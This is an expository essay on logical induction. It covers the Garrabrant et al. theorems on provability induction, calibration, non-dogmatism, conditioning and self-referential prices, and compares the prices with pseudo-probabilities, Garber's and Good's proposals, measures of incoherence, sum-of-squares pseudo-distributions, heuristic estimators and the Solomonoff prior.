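A method can easily get theorems right in the limit by assigning every sentence probability 0 and changing that to 1 when the prover lists the sentence. A logical inductor also has to assign many theorems probabilities near 1 long before the prover lists them, and the results that establish this are about sequences of sentences.

Call a sequence S_1, S_2, S_3, … efficiently generated if a program can write down S_n in a number of steps polynomial in n. Only the writing has to be quick. Deciding whether S_n is true may take as long as you like. The central result, provability induction, is that if every S_n in such a sequence is a theorem, then

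P_n(S_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

In other words, for any margin ε there is a day N after which the price of S_n on day n is always within ε of 1. If PA refutes every S_n, the prices go to 0 instead.

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA has no general proof of this. Let S_n be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. S_n can be proved by running the program, but suppose this takes the prover 2^n days. The prover then settles S_40 after about a trillion days. If N is less than 40, the market prices S_40 close to 1 on day 40.

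The theorem's proof uses a trader that waits until some S_n costs less than 1 − ε on day n, buys one ticket, waits for S_n to be proved, and then repeats. It gains at least ε each time and never has more than $1 at stake. It may wait a trillion days between purchases, but its profits still count because the criterion sets no deadline for them. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't limit how long the prices take to settle at or above 1 − ε. N can be any size, so the paper overstates the result when it describes this kind of learning as happening "in a timely manner".

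Matching sentence n with day n is just a convenience. The even-numbered members of an efficiently generated sequence also form such a sequence, as do the odd-numbered ones, so the market eventually handles two new sentences a day, or n² of them by day n. If the limiting prices P_∞(S_n) approach some efficiently computable pattern p_n, then for large n the price of S_n stays close to p_n from day n onward.

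If every program in a sequence halts, the price of "program n halts" goes to 1, even if the running times are extremely long. If none of them halts, PA may be unable to prove it, but the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0 for any computable function f, however fast it grows. Similarly, the price of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" goes to 1.

Prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences before the market can predict which sentences are true. Suppose that for each n, PA proves that exactly one of k sentences is true, and that an efficient program can generate all these sentences. Then the sum of their k prices on day n goes to 1. In the example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must eventually add up to about 1. If they kept adding up to 1.20, a trader could make a Dutch book by selling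 one ticket on each. The general theorem covers every linear inequality that holds between the truth values of efficiently generated sentences. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, for example, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even if the market can't yet predict which three are true. Prices are therefore coherent on finite days, but only approximately, and only far enough along each sequence.

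### Frequencies and calibration

Many sequences mix true and false sentences with no usable pattern. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues define randomness relative to the market. Let T_i be 1 if S_i is a theorem and 0 if PA refutes it. A selection rule gives each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which an efficient program must be able to write as a continuous formula in the prices up to that day, and the weights must add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

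(w_1T_1 + … + w_nT_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → p.

Suppose an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences S_1, S_2, ... is true with limiting frequency p, and no efficient way of picking out sentences finds a group that is true more or less often than the rest. Then P_n(S_n), the probability the inductor gives S_n on day n, converges to p.

The paper's example uses the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for the prover to keep up. If these digits are pseudorandom in the required sense, which is unproved, the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows. The trader that enforces this works like the careful buyer of odd digits, but buys when the price is clearly below 0.1. A tenth of its tickets pay out whichever days it chooses, because the definition of pseudorandomness covers the trader's rule for choosing days.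 The price for each particular digit still ends at 0 or 1 once the prover reaches that digit.

Calibration instead concerns how often sentences priced in a given range are true. The guarantee applies to any efficiently generated sequence in which PA settles every sentence, provided that P_n(S_n) lies between a and b on infinitely many days. (The formal version counts days near the edges of the range fractionally.) If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to a number from a to b. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

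The paper proves the theorem in an appendix, but a simple trader shows why it is plausible. Suppose the price is near 0.80 on infinitely many days and only 60% of the sentences on those days are true. After m such days, the trader sells 1/m of a ticket on each of the next m of them, for about 80 cents in total. It will owe about 60 cents, so it gains about 20 cents, and it can never owe more than $1. Once the prover settles all these sentences, the trader begins another round with a larger m.

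A forecaster can achieve calibration by cheating, for instance by giving 80% to a few certainties to offset too many failures among its other 80% forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, that for any selection rule of the kind just defined, the weighted average of P_i(S_i) − T_i comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. So no efficient rule can pick out a group of sentences whose prices are persistently too high or too low.

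A guarantee that holds only "infinitely often" is weak, because prices can still look badly biased almost all the time. Imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and more sentences, where a single unpredictable digit of pi makes each whole block true or false. A price of 0.5 for every sentence is sensible. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to its end are true, and if the block of 10,000 is then false, the proportion falls to 10% or less. The paper handles such cases with a weaker definition of pseudorandomness, which considers only selection rules that put a limited total weight on each stretch of days, so that earlier answers have time to come in. Prices on the blocks then do converge to 0.5 if the digits are hard enough to predict. If an efficient program can settle each selected sentence before the next one comes up, the average error converges to 0.

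### Sentences that no proof settles

If PA does not prove S, then P_∞(S) < 1, and if PA does not refute S, then P_∞(S) > 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. The argument for the second claim uses a trader that starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on a ticket for S when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many tickets for a total of $1. Because PA never refutes S, there is always a plausible world in which each ticket is worth $1, so the trader's possible gains have no limit.

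The sentence "PA is consistent" shows how this differs from provability induction. Its finite versions, that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, have prices that approach 1 as n grows. The limiting price of the general sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute it.

How far the limiting price stays from 0 and 1 depends on how hard the sentence is to describe. Let κ(S) be the prefix complexity of S, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints S. There is a constant C > 0 such that

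P_∞(S) ≥ C × 2^-κ(S) if PA does not refute S, and

P_∞(S) ≤ 1 − C × 2^-κ(S) if PA does not prove S.

Each extra bit of complexity halves the lower bound. A trader could divide $1 among all sentences, allot about 2^-κ(S) to S, and spend the allotment in instalments as the price falls. No program can compute κ(S), but the trader can increase an allotment when it finds a shorter program. If the price of S fell to a thousandth of its allotment, a tenth of the allotment would buy 100 tickets. If no constant C worked, there would be sentences with ever lower prices relative to their allotments, and the trader's possible gains would be unlimited. The theorem doesn't give the size of C, which depends on the inductor, so we can't calculate a numerical bound from it.

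A logical inductor cannot meet Gaifman's condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, which requires the price of a general claim to go to 1 as the prover confirms more and more of its instances. Mercier and colleagues prove that this condition and coherence together force probability 1 on every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 on every false one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define that assignment, so a computer can't approximate it. A general claim that is true but unprovable therefore keeps a limiting price below 1, however many instances the prover confirms.

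### Conditional prices

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that non-dogmatism makes it easy to condition on a sentence that the prover has not settled. The conditional price is the usual ratio,

P_n(A | B) = P_n(A and B) / P_n(B),

except that it counts as 1 whenever the ratio would be 1 or more, or P_n(B) is 0. The cap is necessary because early prices can be absurd. With "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01, the ratio would be 1,200%. The theorem is that the conditional prices P_n( · | B) themselves form a logical inductor, for the theory that consists of PA together with B.

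A pair of trades shows why. Suppose "A and B" costs 30 cents and B costs 50 cents, so the price of A conditional on B is 60 cents. A trader buys one ticket on "A and B" and sells 0.6 of a ticket on B, for a net cost of zero. If B is false, both tickets pay nothing. If B is true, the trader gains 40 cents when A is true and loses 60 cents when A is false, just as if it had bought A for 60 cents. Any strategy that profits from the conditional prices can therefore be converted into one that profits from the original prices.

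One can even condition on one more axiom each day, which can turn a logical inductor for pure logic into one for PA. This works because a logical inductor assigns a positive limiting price to the whole of any consistent list of axioms that a computer can generate, even if the list is infinite. If it treated the axioms as independent coin tosses, the price of the first n together would be 2^-n, which goes to 0.

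The theorem does not cover conditioning on a sentence that PA can refute, because adding such a sentence to PA makes it inconsistent, and the guarantees assume consistency. If "the googolth digit of pi is even" is false, its price may still be positive until the prover refutes it, so the 0/0 problem does not arise. The conditional price of an unrelated conjecture might be sensible in the meantime, but no theorem guarantees that.

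### Expected values

To handle quantities as well as yes-or-no claims, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable. This is a formula X that, provably, exactly one number satisfies, such as "the output of this program on input 7". They consider only variables whose value provably lies between 0 and 1. The expected value of X on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

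Suppose that on day 5 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 0.2", "X > 0.4", "X > 0.6" and "X > 0.8" are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The paper's formula averages these prices, so E_5(X) = 2.4/5 = 0.48. An average of n prices is always between 0 and 1. The more familiar method, which multiplies the price of each interval by a value in it and adds up the results, can give a number outside that range. For example, an immature market might price all five intervals at 0.9. Using their lower ends, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the familiar method would then give 1.8, even though X can't exceed 1.

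E_n(X) is also the price in dollars of 1/n of a ticket on each of the n sentences, and these tickets eventually pay X dollars, to within 1/n of a dollar. The arguments about tickets therefore apply to expected values too. E_n(X) converges as n grows, and if one variable is provably a weighted sum of two others, its expected value approaches the same weighted sum of theirs. If X is 1 when the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 when it is false, E_n(X) approaches the price of the conjecture.

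The restriction to values between 0 and 1 is mild when a quantity has known limits, since a number that is provably between 0 and 1,000 can be divided by 1,000. The definition doesn't cover a quantity with no known upper limit, which matters for quantities such as the number of observers.

### Prices of sentences about prices

The prices come from a computer program, so arithmetic can describe them, and the market has to price claims about itself. Let S_1, S_2, … be efficiently generated, choose bounds a and b, and let the margins δ_n shrink to 0 in an efficiently computable way. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

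- if P_n(S_n) is between a + δ_n and b − δ_n, the price of "a < P_n(S_n) < b" is above 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(S_n) is below a − δ_n or above b + δ_n, the price of that sentence is below ε_n.

So if S_n costs 0.60 on some late day, "the price of S_n today is between 0.50 and 0.70" costs nearly $1 that day. The prover can confirm this only later, by rerunning the market's computation. A trader already has the day's prices as inputs, so it could buy such tickets whenever they were cheap and wait for the proof. Near the bounds, its orders must change gradually with the price, so the theorem doesn't cover prices within δ_n of either bound.

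A sentence about its own price is a harder case. Let S_n be true exactly when P_n(S_n) is below 0.80. The price P_n(S_n) provably converges to 0.80. If it were clearly below or above 0.80 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by buying in the first case and selling in the second, as with the 50-cent sentence that showed why orders must be continuous. The price ends up so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.80 it will fall on.

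Similar results hold for later prices. If f(n) is a later day, P_n(S_n) approaches the day-n expected value of S_n's price on day f(n). Suppose S_n costs 50 cents today and its expected later price is 60 cents. A trader could buy S_n and sell the bundle of tickets that pays out the later price. On day f(n), the trader could sell S_n for exactly the amount owed on the bundle, keeping 10 cents. So a logical inductor's prices can't stay below the later prices it expects.

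### One sentence on one day

All these theorems are about limits or what happens far enough along a sequence. None of them gives the day after which the prices are good, and no program can calculate such deadlines for theorems in general. A logical inductor can also have worthless prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues write that "it's hard to say" whether the market will correctly price a particular claim about its own beliefs on a particular day.

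Putting the sentence into a sequence does not solve this problem. "The program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to infinitely many sequences, including one in which the input varies and one in which the output varies. The theorems constrain the prices of later members of each sequence, but they do not establish whether a given member, such as the 32nd, is late enough. This matters for the programs that *Math for AI safety* discusses, which act only if they can prove a required statement within a fixed budget. When the proof search fails, such a program could use a price instead, but no theorem guarantees that the price is reliable for a one-off decision.

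The theorems allow three outcomes for the twin prime conjecture. Its price goes to 1 if PA proves it and to 0 if PA refutes it. If PA does neither, the price settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1 that can differ from one logical inductor to another. A price of 0.95 or 0.02 on day 1,000 is compatible with all three outcomes.

Provability induction does apply to a related sequence. Let S_n be the claim that some pair of twin primes lies above n. If the twin prime conjecture is true, each S_n can be proved by exhibiting a pair and checking it. The inductor's probability for S_n on day n therefore goes to 1, and the same holds for pairs above f(n) for any computable f. The conjecture is the claim that all the S_n are true, but its own probability may still settle well below 1 because Gaifman's condition fails.

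Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper by asking how much more confident mathematicians should have become in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. A logical inductor's estimate is the difference between its probability for the conjecture given Zhang's theorem and its unconditional probability. On any given day either probability could be far off, so the difference could even have the wrong sign.

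## Are these numbers probabilities or pseudo-probabilities?

The term "pseudo-probability" has no standard definition. Physicists use it, or the related "quasi-probability", for certain negative numbers in quantum theory. Engineers sometimes use it for the scores of an image classifier. Computer scientists use "pseudo-distributions" for objects that pass a limited set of tests for being a probability distribution. In discussions of logical uncertainty, a pseudo-probability is usually a number that someone uses as a probability even though it violates an axiom of probability.

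Three useful tests for such numbers are whether they obey the axioms, whether one can condition on them, and whether someone who bets on them can avoid a certain loss. Numbers can pass some of these tests and fail others. In 1932 the physicist Eugene Wigner described a particle by a function of its position and momentum together. The function is negative in places, so it breaks an axiom, and conditioning on it can give negative answers. But nobody can build a Dutch book from it, because no experiment measures both quantities exactly at once, so a bet on the pair could never be settled. An image classifier's scores, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", are positive and add up to 1 by construction, so they pass all three tests. An engineer might still hesitate to call them probabilities if only 70% of the pictures scored 0.9 for "cat" contain a cat.

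The axioms don't settle what can be called a probability either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, several leading interpretations of probability violate the standard axioms and are still called that, while mass and length satisfy the axioms when scaled to total 1, though they have nothing to do with chance or belief.

### A market on one day

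The prices of a logical inductor are never negative, and in the limit they form a true probability measure. On a particular day they can break both of the other axioms. Suppose H says that a program outputs 0 on input 7, and E says that it gives the same output on inputs 7 and 8. These are invented prices for day 1,000:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| H | 0.40 |
| not-H | 0.60 |
| E | 0.50 |
| H and E | 0.30 |
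| not-H and E | 0.30 |

The prices of H and not-H add up to 1, so they are consistent with each other. But E is true exactly when one of the last two sentences is true, so its price should be the sum of theirs, 0.60. A trader can buy E for 50 cents, sell the two conjunctions for a total of 60 cents, and keep 10 cents whatever the program does.

Now suppose someone wants the probability of H given E. The price of E given H is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and Bayes' theorem gives

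P(H | E) = 0.75 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.60.

Textbooks often expand the denominator into P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H). With these prices, that sum is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, and the answer becomes 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. The two versions of the theorem always agree when the numbers are coherent. The first version also gives not-H a conditional price of 0.60, so anyone betting at those conditional prices would face the two-price Dutch book whenever E turned out to be true.

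The table may have a second fault. If the program's outputs on 7 and 8 differ, the prover will eventually refute E, and a coherent reasoner would have assigned E probability 0 from the start. This fault can be found only by running the program, and correcting the sums would not remove it.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a more extreme case to show why coherence in the limit is not enough. A reasoner could be 100% sure that a program outputs 0 on some input and 100% sure that it outputs 1, until it finishes the computation, and still be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor can't keep doing this along an efficiently generated sequence of such pairs, but it can on any one day. In a separate paper on quickly computable sequences of sentences, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe logical uncertainty as a departure from standard probability theory. Philosophers and statisticians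 had been looking for the smallest workable departure since 1950.

### Probabilities that change through thinking

The statistician I. J. Good introduced probabilities that change through thought alone, which he called evolving probabilities and later dynamic probabilities. In chess, one of his examples, the rules already determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player who can't search every line might consider a win 70% likely, then 40% likely after noticing a good reply for Black. Good also wanted to weigh the expected benefit of further calculation against the effort it takes, which is the allowance Savage asked for.

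Dynamic probabilities may be incoherent at any given moment, and the reasoner only has to move towards coherence as he or she discovers logical relations. The philosopher Daniel Garber criticised this approach in detail in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* (1983). His general complaint is that the theorems of probability would then apply only at the end of inquiry, and we could learn little from the theory about what a rational person believes today.

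He also argues that the approach hardly constrains how beliefs should change. Suppose a scientist gives 0.40 to a hypothesis h and 0.30 to "h and e", then learns that h entails e. The two numbers must now be equal. The scientist can lower the first to 0.30, raise the second to 0.40, or raise both to 0.60, so the discovery may count against h, have no effect on it, or support it. If the scientist was already certain of e, as in the Mercury case, the two numbers were already equal, so coherence requires no change and the discovery can't support h. Garber was also uneasy that a person would learn facts by conditioning and logic by some other method.

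Logical induction descends from Good's idea and escapes some of this criticism. The algorithm always produces definite new prices, although a different logical inductor may produce different ones. If h and e are sentences in its language, the algorithm can also price the sentence "h entails e" and condition on it, even when e already costs $1. Garber's general complaint still applies, because almost everything provable about the prices concerns the long run.

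### Asking less of the reasoner

Garber's own solution keeps the coherence requirement but applies it only to the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. He thinks of probability theory as a hand-held calculator into which a person enters those sentences, not as a scientific robot that assigns probabilities to every sentence science could ever need. One of the entered sentences can be "h entails e", which the calculator treats as a single unit with no internal structure. Any way of labelling such units true or false counts as a possible state of the world, so "h entails e" is true in some states and false in others, regardless of whether h actually entails e.

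Garber's example uses these probabilities, with e already certain:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of h starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The scientist then learns that h entails e, which rules out the right-hand column and raises the probability of h to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This is ordinary conditioning, and all the numbers in the table satisfy the probability axioms.

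If "h entails e" were merely a label, though, nothing would make it behave like a claim about entailment. Garber therefore adds a condition:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

Under this condition, a person who is certain of A and certain that A entails B must be certain of B. Garber proves that the condition doesn't bring back logical omniscience. He constructs a probability function that meets it and gives every sentence of the form "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except claims that a tautology entails a contradiction, which get 0.

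These are genuine probabilities by all three tests, as long as a sure loss means a loss in every state in the table. Someone who has already proved that h entails e can win money from a person who gives it 0.4, just as someone who has looked under the cup can win a bet on the coin. But the theory doesn't predict much. If the table instead has 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, the same discovery lowers the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber accepts that one would have to study the history to find out whether physicists really had credences that would make the discovery raise the probability of h. The philosopher Clark Glymour, whose problem about old evidence Garber was trying to solve, replied that the structural connection between theory and evidence is what matters and that the degree of belief is "at best, epiphenomenal", a by-product.

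Hacking had required even less in 1967. He applied the axioms only to logical relations that the person knows, and he did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. A person can know p and know that p implies q without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. Garber's condition excludes such a person. Hacking's version is more realistic, but a bookmaker who does put the two together can make a certain profit without any information that the bettor lacks. Garber objects to tying coherence to a person's logical knowledge because doing so preserves little of the mathematics and relies on the disputed notion of knowledge.

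In 2004, Gaifman proposed a middle position. His reasoner assigns probabilities to a finite stock of sentences and has to respect only the logical relations it can prove using sentences in that stock. If every proof that the googolth digit of pi is odd uses sentences outside the stock, the reasoner may assign that claim a probability of 0.5. Adding sentences to the stock can make a proof available, which forces the probability to 1. So each stock sets a definite standard of coherence, and the standard becomes stricter as the reasoner considers more sentences.

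Good proposed another solution, which he called the statistician's stooge. An assistant computes the digit of pi, and the statistician assigns a probability to what the assistant will report, ignoring the fact that the report is about that digit. The report is an ordinary event, so the usual axioms apply to it. Seidenfeld and colleagues associate this device with a failure of total evidence, the rule that one should use everything one knows. They prefer to allow the numbers to be incoherent and to measure how incoherent they are.

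### Measuring incoherence

The size of a guaranteed loss is a poor measure of incoherence on its own because it grows with the stakes. Someone who prices both S and not-S at 0.51 loses 2 cents on a pair of $1 tickets but $20 on a pair of $1,000 tickets. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane treat each bet as an investment and divide the sure loss by the amount one party puts up. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they add a neutral divisor, which favours neither party. Below, the neutral divisor is the total face value of the tickets, for a person who buys one $1 ticket on S and one on not-S.

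| Price of each ticket | Sure loss | Divided by buyer's stake | Divided by seller's stake | Divided by face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.20/1.20 = 16.7% | 0.20/0.80 = 25% | 0.20/2 = 10% |
| 0.51 | $0.02 | 0.02/1.02 = 1.96% | 0.02/0.98 = 2.04% | 0.02/2 = 1% |

The first person is much more incoherent than the second, whichever of the three divisors is used. Measuring the degree of incoherence is useful because respectable practices can be incoherent too. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (2002) applies the method to scientists who test every hypothesis at the same level, such as 0.05, regardless of how the data are distributed. That practice is incompatible with maximising expected utility, but the rate of sure loss can be used to distinguish slight incoherence from severe incoherence.

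One can also measure how far the prices are from the nearest coherent ones. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares such distances with Dutch book measures and recommends one Dutch book measure and a distance that corresponds to it. The two approaches can match in simple cases. Moving the prices from 0.60 and 0.60 to 0.50 and 0.50 takes a total change of 0.20, and the sure loss on $1 tickets was also 20 cents.

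Seidenfeld and colleagues suggest using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about mathematics. I think this works better for some faults than for others. Suppose the googolth digit of pi is odd and a person prices the sentence saying so at 0.50. By the standards of arithmetic, selling a $1 ticket on it at that price is a sure loss of 50 cents, or 50% of the face value. The sensible price of 0.50 therefore gets a far worse score than the foolish pair of 0.60 and 0.60, which scored 10%. The person also can't calculate this score without finding out whether the digit is odd. If we count only sure losses that the person could discover by checking how the sentences fit together, as Gaifman's approach would suggest, 0.50 scores zero and the foolish pair still scores 10%.

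### Passing every simple test

Pseudo-distributions come from the sum-of-squares method, which computer scientists use on hard optimisation problems. Unlike a logical inductor's numbers, their values can be negative but always add up correctly.

When three coins are tossed, at most two of the three pairs can differ, because if two coins differ, the third must match one of them. Suppose someone claims that each pair differs with probability 3/4. The probabilities for any single pair are valid, with 3/8 for heads-tails, 3/8 for tails-heads and 1/8 for each way of matching. But the expected number of differing pairs would be 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, which is more than 2. To reproduce these figures, the probability that all three coins match would have to be −1/8. One such assignment gives −1/16 to each of the two outcomes in which all the coins match and 3/16 to each of the other six, for a total of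 1.

The formal definition, which the computer scientists Boaz Barak and David Steurer use in their lectures on the method, writes heads as +1 and tails as −1. A pseudo-distribution of degree d assigns a weight μ(x) to each outcome x so that

- the weights add up to 1, and
- the weighted sum of f(x)² is at least 0 for every polynomial f of degree at most d/2.

A square is never negative, so a real distribution passes the test for every f. The weights for the three coins pass it at degree 2, where f has the form a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₃. The average of its square works out as

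a² + ½[(b − c)² + (b − d)² + (c − d)²],

which can't be negative. At degree 4 they fail. The polynomial 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ equals 4 when all three coins match and 0 otherwise, so the average of its square is 16 × (−1/8) = −2.

Checking only simple tests saves a lot of computation. A real distribution over n coins covers 2^n outcomes, but a computer can search the pseudo-distributions of a fixed degree in time polynomial in n. Barak and Steurer suggest thinking of a pseudo-distribution as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. A higher degree corresponds to more computing power, and at degree 2n every pseudo-distribution over n coins is a real distribution.

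Conditioning is possible but lowers the degree. Given that the first coin landed heads, the second lands heads with a sensible probability of (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4, but the probability that the second and third both land heads is (−1/16)/(1/2) = −1/8. Even a bettor who bets only on single pairs can be made to lose money. Suppose a bookmaker sells them three tickets for 75 cents each, one for each pair, and each ticket pays $1 if the two coins differ. The tickets cost $2.25 in total and pay at most $2. Passing limited tests therefore protects a bettor only against bookmakers who are limited in the same way, and a logical inductor's guarantee also has this form.

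### Estimates that presume independence

Mathematicians often make estimates they can't prove by treating related facts as independent. A whole number near 10^100 is prime with probability about 1/230. If the primality of N and N + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 1 in 53,000 values of N. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the chance that neither is divisible by 2, so a better estimate is about 1 in 26,000. The same argument for the factor 3 multiplies the chance by 3/4 and gives 1 in 35,000. Continuing through all the primes gives about 1 in 40,000. None of these steps proves that twin primes near 10^100 exist, and each new argument can overturn the previous estimate.

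Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn this habit into a definite procedure called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments, and returns an estimate. It treats two quantities as independent unless an argument on the list connects them. Unlike sampling, it doesn't involve testing, say, a thousand random numbers to see how many are prime. The paper's main open problem is whether any estimator accepts the arguments that mathematicians find valid without also accepting spurious ones.

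Its successor, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), discusses the properties such an estimator should have. Linearity requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates, so the estimates for a sentence and its negation would always add up to 1. Respect for proofs means, for example, that the estimate of a quantity can't be negative once the estimator is given a proof that the quantity is nonnegative. An estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. If an estimator predicts that a further argument will raise an estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimate should already be 0.6. A logical inductor approaches a similar property over time, but the paper requires it of every estimate. The paper also describes obstacles to constructing estimators whose errors average out to zero, so it is still unclear whether any estimator meets all these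 requirements.

If a suitable estimator exists, heuristic estimates would come closer to the axioms than a logical inductor's daily prices. The estimator conditions by adding an argument to its list, which is different from supposing that a sentence is true. The theory does not directly cover bets. A person could use the estimates as prices, but whether that leads to a sure loss depends on which arguments the bookmaker has and the person lacks.

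### Does an incoherent number mean anything?

The best reason to call logical prices credences is that we can use them as credences. If the price for a remote digit being odd is 0.50, a bettor who follows it will buy a $1 ticket on that claim at 40 cents and refuse it at 60, and both are good decisions. Over a long sequence of sentences, a logical inductor's prices have no persistent bias that an efficient rule could find. The prices can be incoherent, but so are most people's opinions about coins and horses, and we don't normally conclude that those people have no credences.

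Garber, however, warns that without coherence at each moment the Bayesian theory would "reduce to an idealized psychology", a description of what people happen to think. Incoherent credences are also hard to interpret. If a credence is a fair price for a bet that pays $1, then someone with credence 0.60 in both S and not-S seems to regard each bet as fair at $0.60, though together they are obviously unfair because they cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1. It's hard to say what such a person believes about S.

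A commenter on the LessWrong post *approaching logical probability* raises a more radical doubt, which would apply even to coherent numbers. Whether a program buys a ticket is a logical fact, and the program settles it by deciding. The program's uncertainty about such facts is therefore partly under its own control, so the commenter suspects that no definition of probability can be correct without saying what the agent will use the probability for. This is a serious difficulty for a program that reasons about its own choices, but it doesn't affect probabilities for the digits of pi, which don't depend on anyone's decisions.

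For sentences of that ordinary kind, the objection about meaning is strong when prices don't sum correctly but weak when they merely give some weight to a falsehood. Credences of 0.50 in odd and 0.50 in even are a proper probability distribution over two possibilities that a person can't yet tell apart. Garber's table shows that one can condition on such credences without trouble.

Prices that don't add up are still informative, but less precise than they look. In the invented market above, E was 10 cents too cheap compared with its two parts. One repair lowers "not-H and E" from 0.30 to 0.20 and leaves the other prices unchanged, which makes the probability of H given E 0.60. Another spreads the correction evenly, lowering both conjunctions to about 0.267 and raising E to about 0.533, which makes that probability 0.50. Both repairs change the prices by a total of 0.10, the smallest change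 that works, so distance from coherence gives no reason to prefer either one. Suppose someone offers a $1 ticket on H, to be cancelled if E is false. At 40 cents, the ticket is worth buying under both repairs. At 55 cents, it is worth buying only under the first, and the market's prices for that day don't determine which repair to use.

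## How does the Solomonoff prior compare on logical questions?

The prices in that invented market were hard to use because they did not add up. The Solomonoff prior has a milder, easily repaired form of this fault, and one updates it by Bayes' theorem instead of replacing it every day. But no computer can calculate it, and it assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, not to sentences. To use it on arithmetic, one must first turn the sentences into observations.

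### Adding up the weights of programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s. It uses a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. The machine reads its program as a string of bits and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever going back to change it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the prior of a string x as

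M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to one already counted. If someone picked the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, M(x) would be the probability that the output begins with x. A string therefore gets a high prior if a short program prints it or if many programs do.

Suppose a machine has only four programs whose output begins with 0.

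| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 8/64 | 0000000… |
| B | 4 bits | 4/64 | 0101010… |
| C | 5 bits | 2/64 | 00, then nothing more, though the program keeps running |
| D | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0000, then 1s forever |

Before any observation, M(0) is 15/64. After the observation 0000, only A and D remain. A predicts another 0 and D predicts a 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9, or about 89%.

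Program C causes the fault mentioned above because it never prints a third bit. The weight of 00 is 8/64 + 2/64 + 1/64 = 11/64, but the weights of 000 and 001 add up to 9/64. The missing 2/64 makes M a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that some probability can disappear as the string gets longer. Neth notes that someone who bets according to such weights is open to a Dutch book. The usual repair, called normalisation, divides the weights of x0 and x1 by their sum, so that the two predictions add up to 1. Another option is to treat the missing weight as the probability that the sequence ends there.

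For any sequence generated by a program of k bits, the probabilities that the Solomonoff prior gives to wrong bits add up to at most k × ln 2, plus a constant that does not depend on the sequence. For a 100-bit program, this limit is about 69 plus the constant, however long the sequence is.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

Someone running program C sees it output two zeros and then nothing for a long time, and can't tell whether a third bit is coming. No general procedure can settle such questions. One can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight once its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such quantities, and an estimate of a ratio can move away from the right value before it moves back.

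No computable method can learn every computable sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the argument in *Solomonoff induction*. For any program that outputs a probability for the next bit after every string, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the program gives 50% or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the program, yet the program never predicts it better than a coin toss would.

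The same limit applies to logical inductors, because their daily prices are computable. Their guarantees still hold, because these cover only patterns that an efficient program can generate, and computing the troublesome sequence requires running the market itself.

### Feeding theorems to the prior

The Solomonoff prior cannot represent uncertainty about what a program prints, because its definition uses the actual output of every program. It therefore presupposes the answers to the questions that logical uncertainty is about. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a theory of good reasoning that assumes logical omniscience.

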